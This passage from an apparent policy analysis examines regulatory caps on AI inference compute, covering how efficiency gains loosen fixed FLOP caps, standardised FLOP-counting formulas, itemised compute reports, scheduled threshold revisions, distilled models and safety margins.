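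### How fast does a fixed cap loosen?

Few providers publish how the computation behind a typical request changes over time, but Google has published a related figure for energy. *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint* (2025) reports that the median energy per text prompt in Google's Gemini apps fell by a factor of 33 over 12 months. At a steady pace, that would mean halving about every ten weeks.

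The figure measures energy, not the number of operations Google saved. Using chips that need less energy per operation or spreading the energy of idle machines over more prompts lowers it without changing the FLOP count. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, reports that a factor of 23 came from improvements to the models and 1.4 from better use of the hardware. Google also didn't hold the output fixed, and says that the responses got better over the same period. The median prompt may have changed too.

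Even so, a 33-fold change in one year makes it doubtful that a fixed cap would stay as strict for long. The available rates for computation itself come from training. Aguirre gives a factor of 2.5 per year for image recognition, and Ansari gives roughly three for the training compute needed to reach a given ability on the most demanding benchmarks. If the FLOPs for a given inference task fell by 2.5 times a year, a cap of 2 × 10¹⁶ would, after three years, allow work that took 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs at the start. To keep the cap equally strict, the regulator would have to lower it to 1.3 × 10¹⁵.

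### Can better rules repair the cap?

The most useful fix is to specify a formula for counting each model's FLOPs. For the running example, it would be 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token plus 2.6 million for each earlier token in the context. For latent attention, the formula also has to specify the order of multiplication, which can change the count by a factor of up to 127. Aguirre wants a standards organisation to write the technical rules, starting with NIST in the United States. A company that doesn't want to reveal its model's size could register the formula confidentially and publish a rounded upper bound.

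Itemised reports would help with the parts that a formula leaves out. Casper, Bailey and Schreier proposed such reports for training. For the agent task with full reuse, five guesses per round, an acceptance rate of 0.8 and a 3.5-billion-parameter draft model, a report could look like this:

| Item | Token passes | FLOPs without attention |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt tokens | 38,500 | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
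| Tokens written | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Rejected guesses | 6,260 | 0.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Draft model | 52,000, in the smaller model | 0.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Old tokens processed again | 0 | 0 |
| Cached tokens read | none (541,500 tokens read) | 0 |

The top two rows add up to the model FLOPs, and all the rows together add up to the 8.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs that the hardware executes. A law could cap the model FLOPs and require only disclosure of the rest. The provider would then have no reason to switch off speculative decoding, and an auditor could still see an unusually large amount of discarded work. Preparation needs its own row, with the number of tasks that have shared it so far. Ansari found no commercial product for two of the rows, rejected guesses and the draft model.

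Scheduled revisions can deal with a cap's gradual loosening. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission amend the Act's training threshold as algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if it judged that safe.

For distilled models, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest dividing the training threshold by the factor by which distillation reduces training computation, which they put at up to ten. They also suggest regulating any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold. Reducing the inference cap tenfold, to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, would let the student attempt the agent task twice instead of 25 times, ignoring the FLOPs used by attention. But no single reduction fits all students, because distillation cuts training computation by a factor of anywhere from 2.5 to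 50 in the examples that Pistillo and Villalobos collect.

A safety margin in the cap can cover small differences in FLOPs, but not missing caches. The cap of 2 × 10¹⁶ is about twice the task's model FLOPs on a fully cached stack, which covers every version of speculative decoding in the opening table. Leaving out attention, the regulator would have to raise the cap to 8.3 × 10¹⁶ to let the stack without reuse finish its 20 calls, and the fully cached stack could then make 290 calls. With attention included, the cap would have to be 1.1 × 10¹⁷, and the fully cached stack could make about 115 calls.

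Such a wide margin is acceptable if the cap is meant to stop a model from using a hundred times its normal computation on a task. A cap of 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, counting attention, would let either stack complete the 20-call task and would still stop the cached one long before it reached a hundred times its usual total. A contract that allows a supplier 20 percent more computation than agreed needs a narrower margin, which it could get by using model FLOPs. A 21st call would then raise the total by about 4 percent, not counting attention, and losing the cache during a pause wouldn't raise it at all.
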